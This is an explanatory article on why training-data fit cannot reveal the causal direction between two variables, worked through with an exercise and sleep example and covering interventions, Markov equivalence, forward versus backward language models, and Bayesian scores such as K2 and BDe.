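# Why fit to training data cannot reveal causal direction between two variables, and what interventions add

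## Two variables, two factorisations and what a causal arrow claims

Causal discovery is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with working out from data which variables cause which. Its smallest case has only two variables. For example, people who exercise tend to sleep well, which might be because exercise improves sleep or because rested people have more energy for exercise. A survey table showing whether each person exercises and whether they sleep well cannot settle the question on its own, however many people it covers, because either explanation can fit it perfectly. An outside intervention, such as handing out free gym passes and then looking at how people sleep, can often settle it. In their textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) describe the two-variable problem as arguably "both the most fundamental and the least realistic"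 part of the subject.

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), the statistician Ronald Fisher warned that without prior causal knowledge, a correlation between A and B leaves open whether A causes B, B causes A, or both happen alongside common causes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar list into a principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956): if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both.

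### The table

Let X = 1 if a person exercises regularly and X = 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the person sleeps well and Y = 0 if not. The proportions below are made up.

| | Sleeps well (Y=1) | Sleeps badly (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises (X=1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Does not exercise (X=0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four inner numbers make up the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination. The totals are the marginal distributions P(X) and P(Y), which each describe one variable alone. Exercise and good sleep are positively correlated here. The share of people who both exercise and sleep well is 0.3, but it would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the two were independent.

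The conditional distribution P(Y|X) gives the probability of each value of Y among people with a given value of X. It is the joint probability P(X, Y) divided by the marginal probability P(X), so P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X). Writing a joint distribution as a marginal times a conditional is called factorisation. With two variables, there are two ways to do this, P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y).

With X first, P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where

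- P(X=1) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4
- P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75
- P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

With Y first, P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y), where

- P(Y=1) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6
- P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

We can describe the same population in two ways. One is that 40% of people exercise, and three quarters of them sleep well, compared with a third of everyone else. The other is that half of all people sleep well, and 60% of them exercise, compared with 20% of the bad sleepers. Each description uses three numbers, and both give the same four cells. For example, the share of people who do both is 0.4 × 0.75 or 0.5 × 0.6, which is 0.3 either way. This arithmetic involves no causes and would work just as well for birth month and shoe size.

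### Models and how well they fit

A factorisation becomes a causal claim when someone reads it as a description of how the data arose. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) set up two candidate models in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. The X→Y model has separate parameters for P(X) and P(Y|X), and represents the hypothesis that exercise affects sleep. The Y→X model has separate parameters for P(Y) and P(X|Y), and represents the hypothesis that sleep affects exercise. The model that matches how the data arose is the true-direction model, and the other is the reversed model.

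The usual way to compare models is by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data. Suppose ten people fall into the cells in exact proportion, so that three exercise and sleep well, one exercises and sleeps badly, two sleep well without exercise, and four do neither. With the probabilities in the table, the likelihood of their answers is 0.3³ × 0.1 × 0.2² × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0000028. This number shrinks with every extra person, so it is easier to use the log loss, which is the average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities of each person's answers, with the sign changed. A lower log loss is better. Here it is 1.28 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A model that has both marginals right but treats exercise and sleep as independent has a log loss of 1.37 nats for the same people.

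Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable, which also minimise log loss. For counts in a table, these values are the relative frequencies. If 400 of 1,000 people exercise and 300 of those 400 sleep well, the estimate of P(Y=1|X=1) is 300/400 = 0.75.

Researchers normally fit a model on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its log loss on the rest, the test data. With 1,000 survey answers, they might train on 800 and test on 200. A model that has only fitted chance patterns in the first 800 will do badly on the other 200, so this is a good check for overfitting. It doesn't help determine causal direction, because the X→Y and Y→X models do equally well on both sets.

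### What the arrow adds

Two causal models that fit the data equally well can still differ in what they predict when someone intervenes on a variable. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of cities, whose joint distribution can be written with either variable first. If we raised the ground under a city, the air would get colder, because the physics that links altitude to temperature would still hold. If we heated the city, its altitude would stay the same. We can therefore say with some confidence that altitude causes temperature, even though nobody will ever carry out either experiment.

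A mechanism is the process that sets a variable given its causes. In a model, each mechanism is represented by one marginal or conditional distribution. If exercise (X) causes sleep (Y), P(X) represents everything that leads people to exercise, and P(Y|X) represents how exercise affects the body and, through it, sleep. If sleep causes exercise, P(X|Y) represents how rested or tired people decide whether to exercise. P(Y|X) can still be calculated using Bayes' rule, but it no longer represents a mechanism.

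A causal graph is a drawing of such a hypothesis, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrow in X→Y is a claim about interventions, which are changes that someone makes to a mechanism from outside. Here it means that intervening on how people come to exercise will affect their sleep, but intervening on how they sleep will not affect their exercise. The factorisation P(X)P(Y|X) holds for the table whether or not that claim is true.

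This reading assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay invariant (the same before and after the intervention). Peters and colleagues think this assumption holds widely, but they acknowledge that it may fail when design or evolution has tuned a system's mechanisms to each other.

A third possibility is that a common cause affects both exercise and sleep. Suppose that half of the people in the survey work night shifts. Of the night workers, 15% exercise and 10% sleep well. Of the others, 65% exercise and 90% sleep well. Within each group, exercise and sleep are independent, but combining the groups reproduces the table exactly. The share of people who do both is 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the other three cells match too. If the survey did not ask about working hours, shift work is a confounder, meaning an unmeasured common cause of both variables.

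Reichenbach's common cause principle takes its name from this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the principle also holds that a correlation due to a common cause disappears once we hold that cause fixed, as it does within each group of workers. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, the best known being entangled particles in quantum mechanics. Exceptions also arise in ordinary data. If a survey happened to miss most of the people who exercise but sleep badly, it would show a correlation with no causal link behind it. So might a search through thousands of pairs of variables for correlated ones.

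### Conditioning and intervening

The number P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.75 is the share of good sleepers among people who chose to exercise. Computing it means conditioning on exercise, which selects some of the people without changing what anyone does. A health ministry that wants to promote exercise needs a different number, the share of people who would sleep well if everyone exercised. The usual notation for this is P(Y=1|do(X=1)), where "do" marks a value that someone imposes. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines this operation as replacing the mechanism of X with one that always produces the value x.

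Each causal structure implies its own answer, although all three fit the same table:

| Structure | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes sleep | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Sleep causes exercise | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shift work causes both | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If exercise causes sleep, making everyone exercise gives the whole population the 75% rate that exercisers have now. If sleep causes exercise, making everyone exercise does not change how they sleep, and the rate stays at 50%. The last column shows the reverse intervention, in which a hypothetical perfect sleeping pill acts on sleep instead. For an unconfounded pair, conditioning and intervening give the same answer when we act on the cause, but not when we act on the effect. Peters and colleagues illustrate the second case with smoking and tooth colour. White teeth are some evidence that a person does not smoke, but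 whitening a smoker's teeth will not make them quit.

They also give a numerical example. Let the cause C be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the effect E be 4C plus independent noise with the same distribution as C. Among cases where E happens to equal 2, C has mean 8/17 and variance 1/17, so observing E reveals a good deal about C. If instead someone sets E to 2, or to 314,159,265, C still has mean 0 and variance 1.

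### Hard and soft interventions

Compelling people to exercise is a hard intervention. It sets a variable from outside and removes the influence of its usual causes, so tired people and night workers exercise like everyone else. The value can differ between people. If a coin flip determines who must exercise and who must not, exercise still varies, but neither sleep nor working hours affects it.

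That is what happens in a randomised experiment. Fisher relied on chance because an experimenter can never make conditions equal in every respect. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, considers a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The cups will differ in thickness, in the strength and temperature of the tea, and in endless other ways. Serving them in random order protects the test against all these differences, including the ones nobody has thought of.

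Free gym passes are a soft intervention, which means they change the mechanism behind exercise without removing its dependence on its causes. More people will go to the gym, but each person still decides whether to go, so if rest leads people to exercise, rested people will still go more often than tired ones. Exercise is the target in both cases because its mechanism is the one that changes. The survey from before the passes is observational data, since nobody had altered how either variable arises, and it is the baseline for comparison with data from after the passes.

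Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, formalise both kinds of intervention as a switch. While the switch is off, the observational distribution holds. Turning it on replaces one term of the factorisation that follows the causal graph and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with a distribution that depends only on the switch, while a soft intervention replaces it with one that also depends on the causes of X. The switch must directly affect only X, and nothing in the system may influence the switch. The gym passes would break the first condition if they came with a voucher for a better mattress, and the second if they went only to people who had complained of poor sleep.

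A hard intervention removes confounding. After a soft one, night workers would still exercise less than others, and some of the correlation between exercise and sleep would still be due to their shifts. But often only soft interventions are affordable or ethical. Eberhardt and Scheines use the example of income. Assigning people incomes at random would be prohibitively expensive, and cruel to those assigned low ones, whereas adding $10,000 a year to what people already earn is at least conceivable. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling (2024)* gives knocking out a gene as an example of a hard intervention and silencing it as an example of a soft one.

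Some authors use "soft" only for interventions that preserve a variable's dependence on its causes, while *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) uses it for any change of mechanism, with hard interventions as a special case. The broader sense is more convenient with two variables. If exercise causes sleep and there is no confounder, exercise has no causes within the model, so an intervention on exercise has no such dependence to remove or preserve.

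### When data determine the direction

A feature of the world is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The share of people who exercise is identifiable from the survey, because the estimate approaches 0.4 as more people are asked. The direction of causation is not identifiable from the survey. Acharya, Bhadane and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample Complexity of Distinguishing Cause from Effect* that X→Y, Y→X and a hidden common cause can all produce the same joint distribution. When they do, even perfect knowledge of that distribution doesn't show which of them produced it.

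Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they allow exactly the same set of observational distributions. X→Y and Y→X are Markov equivalent. A graph with no arrow and no confounder is not equivalent to them, because it allows only distributions in which X and Y are independent. X and Y are dependent in the exercise table, so that graph cannot produce it. With three or more variables, knowing which are independent given which others is sometimes enough to orient an arrow. With two, the only independence to test is between X and Y themselves, and the result doesn't depend on which way the arrow points.

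Identifiability also depends on one's assumptions and the kind of data one has. Peters and colleagues show that the observational distribution determines the causal direction if we know that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise, and that the cause and the noise are not both normally distributed. That assumption does not apply to a table of yes-or-no answers about exercise and sleep, where the gym passes are more likely to reveal the direction.

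## Proof that both directions fit training and test data equally well

### The counting proof

Suppose that n people answer the survey. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of people with X = i and Y = j, let rᵢ be the number with X = i, and let cⱼ be the number with Y = j. Maximum likelihood sets every parameter to a relative frequency, so the fitted X→Y model has P(X=i) = rᵢ/n and P(Y=j|X=i) = nᵢⱼ/rᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each combination of answers:

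(rᵢ / n) × (nᵢⱼ / rᵢ) = nᵢⱼ / n

The fitted Y→X model has P(Y=j) = cⱼ/n and P(X=i|Y=j) = nᵢⱼ/cⱼ, and their product is

(cⱼ / n) × (nᵢⱼ / cⱼ) = nᵢⱼ / n

Bengio and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. It works for variables with any number of values.

The two fitted models are therefore the same probability distribution, stored in different parameters. Log loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to each person's pair of answers, so the models must have the same log loss on every data set, including data they have never seen. Suppose that 1,000 people answer in the proportions of the exercise table. We train on 800 of them and test on the other 200, and chance divides them like this:

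| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, sleeps well | 250 | 50 |
| Exercises, sleeps badly | 70 | 30 |
| Does not exercise, sleeps well | 170 | 30 |
| Does not exercise, sleeps badly | 310 | 90 |

Both models have a log loss of 1.273 nats on the training data and 1.315 on the test data, so they overfit slightly and by the same amount. If nobody in the training data had exercised and slept badly, both models would have given that combination a probability of zero, and a single such person in the test data would have made both log losses infinite.

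The two models would fit equally well even on a survey taken after the free gym passes, as long as we did not refit them. An intervention helps because it shows which parameters have to change in each model, and these differ between the two.

The two models also have the same number of free parameters. If X has K values and Y has L, the X→Y model has K − 1 free parameters for P(X) and K(L − 1) for P(Y|X), a total of KL − 1. The Y→X model has L − 1 for P(Y) and L(K − 1) for P(X|Y), which is also KL − 1. A criterion that penalises models for having more parameters will therefore penalise these two equally.

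### Comparing the two prediction errors

Since the totals are equal, one might compare how well each variable predicts the other instead. For the population in the exercise table, the log losses of the separate parts are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | 0.673 (exercise) | 0.607 (sleep given exercise) | 1.280 |
| Y→X | 0.693 (sleep) | 0.587 (exercise given sleep) | 1.280 |

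Sleep predicts exercise better than exercise predicts sleep. If exercise causes the changes in sleep, anyone who assumes that the better predictor is the cause will wrongly conclude that sleep affects exercise.

The opposite rule is no better. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, use the identity

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

where H is entropy, the lowest expected log loss that any model can reach. In the example, both sides equal 0.020 nats. The difference in prediction error therefore depends only on the marginals. Good sleep is a coin flip in this population, while exercise is slightly easier to guess because only 40% of people do it.

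In a second town, half of the people exercise, and exercise affects sleep in the same way, so P(Y|X) is unchanged. The log loss is 0.599 for sleep given exercise and 0.603 for exercise given sleep. Sleep given exercise now has the lower loss, the reverse of the first town, although the causal direction is the same.

The choice of error measure matters too. If we guess the more likely answer for each person in the first town, we will guess correctly for 70% of people whether we predict sleep from exercise or exercise from sleep.

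### Normally distributed variables

The same symmetry holds for the most common model of continuous variables. Let X and Y now be scores for exercise and sleep quality, each measured as the difference from its average. Suppose X is normally distributed with variance 1, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and also normal with variance 1.

Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, prove that every linear Gaussian model in one direction has an exact counterpart in the other. If X has variance v and Y = wX + noise with variance s, the counterpart has these parameters:

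- The variance of Y is w²v + s.
- The weight on Y when predicting X is wv / (w²v + s).
- The variance of the noise in X is vs / (w²v + s).

When w, v and s are all 1, Y = X + noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1, describes the same distribution as X = 0.5Y + noise, where Y has variance 2 and the noise has variance 0.5. Apart from a factor of −½, the exponent of the joint density is x² + (y − x)² in the first model and y²/2 + 2(x − y/2)² in the second. Both expand to 2x² − 2xy + y². The constants in front also match, because they depend only on the product of the two variances, and 1 × 1 = 2 × 0.5.

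Both models fit equally well because two variances and a covariance determine the distribution of a pair of jointly normal variables with mean zero, and each model has three parameters to match them. The leftover part X − 0.5Y is uncorrelated with Y. For jointly normal variables, this makes it independent of Y, so it can serve as noise. With other distributions, the leftover part can be uncorrelated with Y and still depend on it, which is why a linear model with non-normal noise can reveal the direction.

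The two models reach the same maximum likelihood on any sample, large or small. Maximum likelihood estimates the weight as Σxy/Σx² in one direction and Σxy/Σy² in the other, and Lungu and colleagues show that their formulas convert all the fitted parameters of one model into those of the other.

Prediction errors are again a poor guide to causal direction. The mean squared error is 1 when we predict sleep from exercise and 0.5 when we predict exercise from sleep. If we record sleep quality in units twice as large, which halves every score, the error for sleep falls to 0.25 while the error for exercise stays at 0.5. The change of units reverses which error is smaller, but it cannot change which variable causes the other.

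### Every joint distribution works in both directions

Peters and colleagues prove the general case using structural models, in which a function computes each variable from its causes and an independent noise term. For any joint distribution of two real-valued variables X and Y, there is a function f and a noise variable N, independent of X, such that Y = f(X, N). Swapping X and Y gives a model in the other direction, X = g(Y, M), with M independent of Y.

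The construction has three steps:

1. For each value x, write down the conditional cumulative distribution function F(y|x), which is the probability that Y is at most y when X = x.
2. Draw N uniformly between 0 and 1, without looking at X.
3. Let f(x, N) be the smallest y for which F(y|x) is at least N.

Programmers use the same method to simulate random variables. In the exercise example, a quarter of people who exercise sleep badly, so someone who exercises sleeps badly if N is at most 0.25 and well otherwise. For people who do not exercise, the threshold is 2/3. A program that first picks exercise with probability 0.4 and then applies these thresholds reproduces the table.

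A second program sets sleep first. It flips a fair coin to decide whether someone sleeps well, then draws M uniformly between 0 and 1. A good sleeper exercises if M is above 0.4, and a bad sleeper exercises if M is above 0.8. This program also reproduces the table, so nobody could tell from the output which program was running. But if someone overwrote the line that sets exercise, sleep would change in the first program and not in the second.

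The proof allows f and g to be arbitrarily complicated. If the rule in one direction is simple, the rule in the other may have to be contrived, but it will fit just as well.

### What the graphs have in common

The graphs alone also show the equivalence, by a criterion that Verma and Pearl published in 1991. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) states that two causal graphs without cycles are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point at the same variable from two variables with no arrow between them.

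X→Y and Y→X have the same skeleton, a single line between X and Y. Neither can contain a v-structure, because a v-structure needs three variables. They therefore meet the criterion for Markov equivalence.

A third variable can sometimes help identify the causal direction. Suppose street noise affects sleep and has no other connection to exercise. If exercise also affects sleep, the two arrows into sleep form a v-structure. Exercise and street noise will be independent in the whole population but generally dependent among good sleepers, because people who sleep well on a noisy street are more likely to have something else helping them sleep, such as exercise. If sleep affects exercise instead, there is no v-structure. People on noisy streets will exercise less, but exercise and street noise will be independent among people who sleep equally well. With no confounders, survey data that included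 street noise could therefore distinguish the two directions.

Asking about mood as well might not help determine the causal direction between exercise and sleep. The chains exercise → sleep → mood and mood → sleep → exercise have the same skeleton and no v-structures, so no independence in the data would distinguish them.

### Cross-validation, more data and bigger models

Cross-validation is a more careful version of the split into training and test data. It divides the data into several parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest. The counting proof applies to each round separately, so with ten parts, the X→Y and Y→X models tie in all ten rounds.

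Surveying more people makes the estimates of the four cells more accurate, but it improves both models equally.

A larger model cannot reduce expected log loss below the entropy of the data. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, write this loss as the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the model's distribution equals the true one and positive otherwise. For the exercise population, the entropy is 1.280 nats. A table with three parameters already achieves this loss, and a neural network with a billion parameters could do no better in either direction.

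If two models differ in expected log loss on the same population, the one with the lower loss matches the distribution more closely, but not necessarily because its arrow points in the right causal direction.

### When the two fits differ

The proofs assume that both models can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. If either assumption fails, one direction can fit better than the other.

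Restricting the models can break the tie. Lungu and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Peters and Bühlmann, who showed that the direction of a linear Gaussian model is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance (a variable with no causes counts as pure noise). In the example Y = X + noise, both variances are 1, so the X→Y model satisfies the condition. The Y→X model fits equally well only with variances of 2 and 0.5. If we force them to be equal, the best fit sets both to 1.25, and the log loss is 0.223 nats higher than the X→Y model's.

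That evidence depends on the units. If we record sleep in units twice as large, the Y→X model has a variance of 0.5 for both sleep and the noise in exercise, while the X→Y model has variances of 1 for exercise and 0.25 for the noise in sleep. The same test then favours Y→X by the same 0.223 nats. Equal variances are informative only if we have a reason to expect them in the units we are using. Restrictions on the shape of the function, or on how noise enters it, can also distinguish the two directions, but they need a similar justification.

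Regularisation can create a gap too. It pulls estimates away from the raw frequencies to reduce overfitting, for example by adding one to every count. Take the ten people from earlier, with 3, 1, 2 and 4 of them in the four cells of the table. With add-one smoothing, the probability that someone exercises and sleeps well is

- 5/12 × 4/6 = 0.278 in the X→Y model
- 6/12 × 4/7 = 0.286 in the Y→X model

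The log losses on these ten people are 1.289 nats for the X→Y model and 1.290 for the Y→X model. The X→Y model would have the same advantage if sleep were the cause, because the ten answers would be the same. With 1,000 people in the same proportions, the gap is less than a millionth of a nat. The gap disappears if we add one to each cell of the joint table and compute both factorisations from the result. Prior distributions over the parameters can similarly give the two models different marginal likelihoods (the likelihood averaged over the prior).

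*Directionality of the Voynich Script* (2025) compares how predictable an undeciphered manuscript is in each reading direction, using add-one smoothing alongside a more elaborate method. The smoothing could cause some of the gap between directions in such a comparison.

Finally, training may stop too early. When Bengio and colleagues trained both models by gradient descent, the true-direction model fitted the data faster, but by the end of training both models fitted the training and test data equally well.

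### Forward and backward language models

The largest experiments on the order of prediction use text. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a backward model predicts each token from the ones after it. For a text of two tokens, X followed by Y, the forward model uses the X→Y factorisation and the backward model uses the Y→X factorisation.

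Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the equality extends to texts of any length and to any fixed order of prediction. They state it in terms of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss per token. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, and the intermediate terms cancel. For three tokens a, b and c, predicting forwards gives

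P(a) × P(a,b)/P(a) × P(a,b,c)/P(a,b) = P(a,b,c)

and starting from c gives the same result. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already noted in 1951 that forward and backward prediction are equally hard in theory. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Shannon also tried the task on people, who found it much harder to guess the previous letter than the next one, but scored only slightly worse.

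Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models in January 2024 that differed only in direction. At larger sizes, the forward model had the lower log loss in every language they tried. The gap tended to grow with model size and with the length of text the model could process at once. But their smallest English model did slightly better backwards, as did a model in *Back to the Future* (2025) when tested on transcripts of telephone conversations. The table gives log loss in nats per token, which is comparable only within a row.

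| Text and model size | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| English web text, 405 million parameters | 2.880 | 2.902 |
| French web text, 405 million parameters | 2.788 | 2.862 |
| English web text, 4.9 million parameters | 4.599 | 4.584 |
| Telephone conversations, 124 million parameters | 3.671 | 3.647 |

Luo and colleagues argued in May 2025 that most earlier comparisons were flawed. Some left out the token that marks the start of a text, and others used a different tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) for reversed text, so the forward and backward models were not scoring the same sequences. Luo and colleagues also criticise Papadopoulos and colleagues on these grounds, perhaps unfairly, since that team used the same tokeniser for both directions in its main comparison and retrained it only as a check.

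The gap remained after the corrections. Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on neuroscience papers, all with the same tokeniser, and the forward models still had slightly lower perplexity. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in July 2025 with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Their backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss.

#### What the gap measures

Some of the 27 models predicted tokens in a fixed scrambled order. In theory, they should have had the same perplexity as the forward and backward models, but theirs was far higher. This gap is not evidence that the scrambled order is further from the causal order of events in neuroscience. Luo and colleagues trace the differences in perplexity to self-attention, the part of the model that sets how much weight each earlier token gets. In models trained on forward or backward text, self-attention gives more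 weight to tokens that are either very near or very far away, and scrambling disrupts the patterns between neighbouring words.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also explain the gap by how hard each direction is to learn. They demonstrate this with strings that contain two prime numbers followed by their product. Both directions have the same entropy, 17.6 nats per string, because the primes and the product determine each other. But a forward model has to learn to multiply, while a backward model has to learn to factor, which is much harder. The forward model reached a log loss of 22.2 nats and the backward model about 30. If the product came first, the backward model would have the easier task.

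Ordinary language may show a milder version of the same effect. A rule that combines only a few pieces of information in one direction often needs many more when reversed. Since people learn and use language forwards, languages may have evolved to keep the forward rules simple. In experiments with artificial languages made of bit strings, models learned the simpler rules more easily, which supports the first part of this explanation. The part about evolution is more speculative.

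By the chain rule, the conditional entropies of the tokens add up to the entropy of the whole text in both directions, so the text before a token is, on average, as informative about it as the text after it. Yin and colleagues' different explanation, that the text before a token is more informative on average, therefore cannot be right as stated. A model can still use more of the available information in one direction than in the other.

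*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) separates these two quantities by measuring excess risk, a model's log loss for Y given X minus the conditional entropy H(Y|X). In the exercise example, the conditional log losses differ (0.607 and 0.587), but the excess risk is zero in both directions because each model has learned the true conditional distribution.

#### Why the gap is not evidence of causal direction

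Sentences don't always mention causes before effects. "She slept well because she had been swimming" mentions the effect first, so a forward model has to predict the effect before it has seen the cause. With only two tokens, where the comparison would match the exercise example, Papadopoulos and colleagues expect no gap between the forward and backward models, because both only have to learn how often each pair occurs.

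A gap in log loss may not affect what a model can do. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained models on neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than models trained on forward text but were at least as good at telling real abstracts from versions with altered results.

Treating the gap as causal evidence requires a further assumption, for instance that mechanisms are easier to learn from cause to effect than in reverse. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention such a link as a possibility, but their experiments do not test it.

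The symmetry means only that the usual training objective doesn't favour one factorisation over another. English read backwards is not English, so a model that matched the distribution of English text perfectly would give the two very different probabilities, whichever end it started from. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that because the objective doesn't distinguish direction, it may fail to capture features of language that depend on direction, such as the flow of a story, but this doesn't follow from the symmetry.

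*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) compared the probability a forward model gives a text with the probability it gives the same sentences in reverse order. The difference was larger for texts in which each sentence describes a consequence of the one before. Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, repeated the comparison with all 24 arrangements of four-sentence texts. In five models, causal order accounted for 71% to 93% of the tendency to rank the written arrangement above the middle of the 24.

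The measure was sensitive to how the text was tokenised. Many tokenisers treat a word differently at the start of a text than after a space. When Taguchi left out the space at the start and rearranged the existing tokens, some words had the wrong tokens for their new positions, and the causal share fell to between 0% and 21%. Tokenising each rearranged text again returned the share to about its earlier level.

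This comparison involves two different texts, so the counting proof does not require their probabilities to be equal. The models have learned from human writing that people usually describe causes before consequences. Taguchi also tested masked language models, which can fill in the same text from left to right or from right to left. If a model's conditional probabilities all came from one joint distribution, the two orders would give every text the same probability. In practice the two probabilities differed somewhat, but the difference only weakly distinguished causal texts from non-causal ones.

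## What Bayesian scores add to likelihood, and why more data does not help

A Bayesian comparison scores each model by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the model's possible parameter values. A prior distribution, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data, sets the weights in this average. The X→Y and Y→X models have equal best fits, but their averages can differ because the prior may put more weight near the best-fitting parameter values in one model than in the other.

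### One hundred people and a uniform prior

Suppose 100 people answer the survey in the proportions of the exercise table, so the four cells contain 30, 10, 20 and 40 people. A uniform prior treats every value of a parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If θ is the share of people who exercise, the average probability of getting these 40 exercisers and 60 non-exercisers is

∫ θ⁴⁰ (1 − θ)⁶⁰ dθ = 40! 60! / 101!

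With an independent uniform prior on each of a model's three parameters, the marginal likelihoods are

- X→Y: (40! 60! / 101!) × (30! 10! / 41!) × (20! 40! / 61!)
- Y→X: (50! 50! / 101!) × (30! 20! / 51!) × (10! 40! / 51!)

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Here nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (51 × 51) / (41 × 61) = 1.04 in favour of X→Y. This way of scoring causal graphs is called the K2 score, which *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 1991 paper by Cooper and Herskovits.

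A Bayes factor of 1.04 is very weak evidence. Someone who thought the two directions equally likely before the survey would now give X→Y a probability of 51%, and someone who was 80% sure of X→Y would become 81% sure. The same 100 answers would give a Bayes factor of 1.04 even if sleep caused exercise, because the factor depends only on the four counts.

Surveying more people barely changes it:

| People surveyed | Bayes factor for X→Y |
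|---|---|
| 10 | 1.029 |
| 100 | 1.040 |
| 1,000 | 1.0415 |
| Limit | 25/24 = 1.0417 |

The same data give much stronger evidence about whether exercise and sleep are related at all. With uniform priors, the 100 answers favour X→Y over a model where the two are independent by more than 1,000 to 1, and this ratio keeps growing as more people answer.

We can also compute a marginal likelihood by predicting the answers one at a time and multiplying the probabilities. After 100 people, the X→Y model gives a probability of 0.2967 that the next person both exercises and sleeps well, and the Y→X model gives 0.2981. As the survey grows, both predictions approach 0.3, so each new answer changes the Bayes factor less than the one before.

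### Where the 25/24 comes from

*Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables* (Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, 2016) derives the limit from what the uniform priors imply about the joint table. Let p be the share of people who exercise and q the share who sleep well. The prior density of a table is 1 / (p(1 − p)) under the X→Y model and 1 / (q(1 − q)) under the Y→X model. The first density is high when few people exercise, because the two cells for exercisers must then add up to a small total.

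For the exercise table, these densities are 1/0.24 ≈ 4.17 and 1/0.25 = 4, and their ratio is 25/24. With enough data, the likelihood rules out every table except those very close to the true one. Both models fit that table equally well, so their Bayesian scores differ only by the ratio of the prior densities.

In the second town from the previous section, where half the people exercise, about 54% of all residents sleep well, and the Bayes factor for X→Y tends to 143/144. The K2 score therefore very slightly favours exercise as the cause in the first town and sleep as the cause in the second, although exercise affects sleep in the same way in both.

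### Scores that treat both directions alike

Now put a single prior on the joint table instead. The Dirichlet distribution is the standard prior for a set of probabilities that add up to one, and Dirichlet(1,1,1,1) gives every possible table of four cells the same density. Its marginal likelihood for the 100 answers is

3! × 30! 10! 20! 40! / 103!

This formula doesn't mention a direction, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1 for any data.

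Le Priol and colleagues prove that a Dirichlet prior on a joint table is the same as independent Dirichlet priors on the marginal and on each row of the conditional, whichever variable comes first. For Dirichlet(1,1,1,1), the conditional probabilities have uniform priors, as in K2, but the marginal has prior density 6p(1 − p) instead of a uniform one, which peaks gently at one half. The factor p(1 − p) cancels the 1 / (p(1 − p)) that caused the difference between the two directions.

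You can think of a prior as imaginary people added to the survey. Dirichlet(1,1,1,1) adds one person to each cell, four in all. K2 adds two people when estimating the marginal (one exerciser and one non-exerciser), but four when estimating the conditional. No single table of imaginary people could contain both totals, and the X→Y and Y→X models end up with different imaginary data.

*Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 1995) builds this consistency into a general score called BDe. The analyst supplies a joint distribution as a prior guess and an equivalent sample size, which is the number of imaginary people whose data would carry the same weight as the guess. BDe derives the prior for every parameter of every graph from that one guess. It gives Markov equivalent graphs the same score, a property called score equivalence.

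BGe is the corresponding score for normally distributed variables. It places a normal-Wishart prior on the mean and inverse covariance matrix of the joint distribution. *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* (Geiger and Heckerman, 2002) shows that no other prior meets its assumptions, the main one being that the parameters of different mechanisms are independent. For two variables, the result needs additional independence assumptions.

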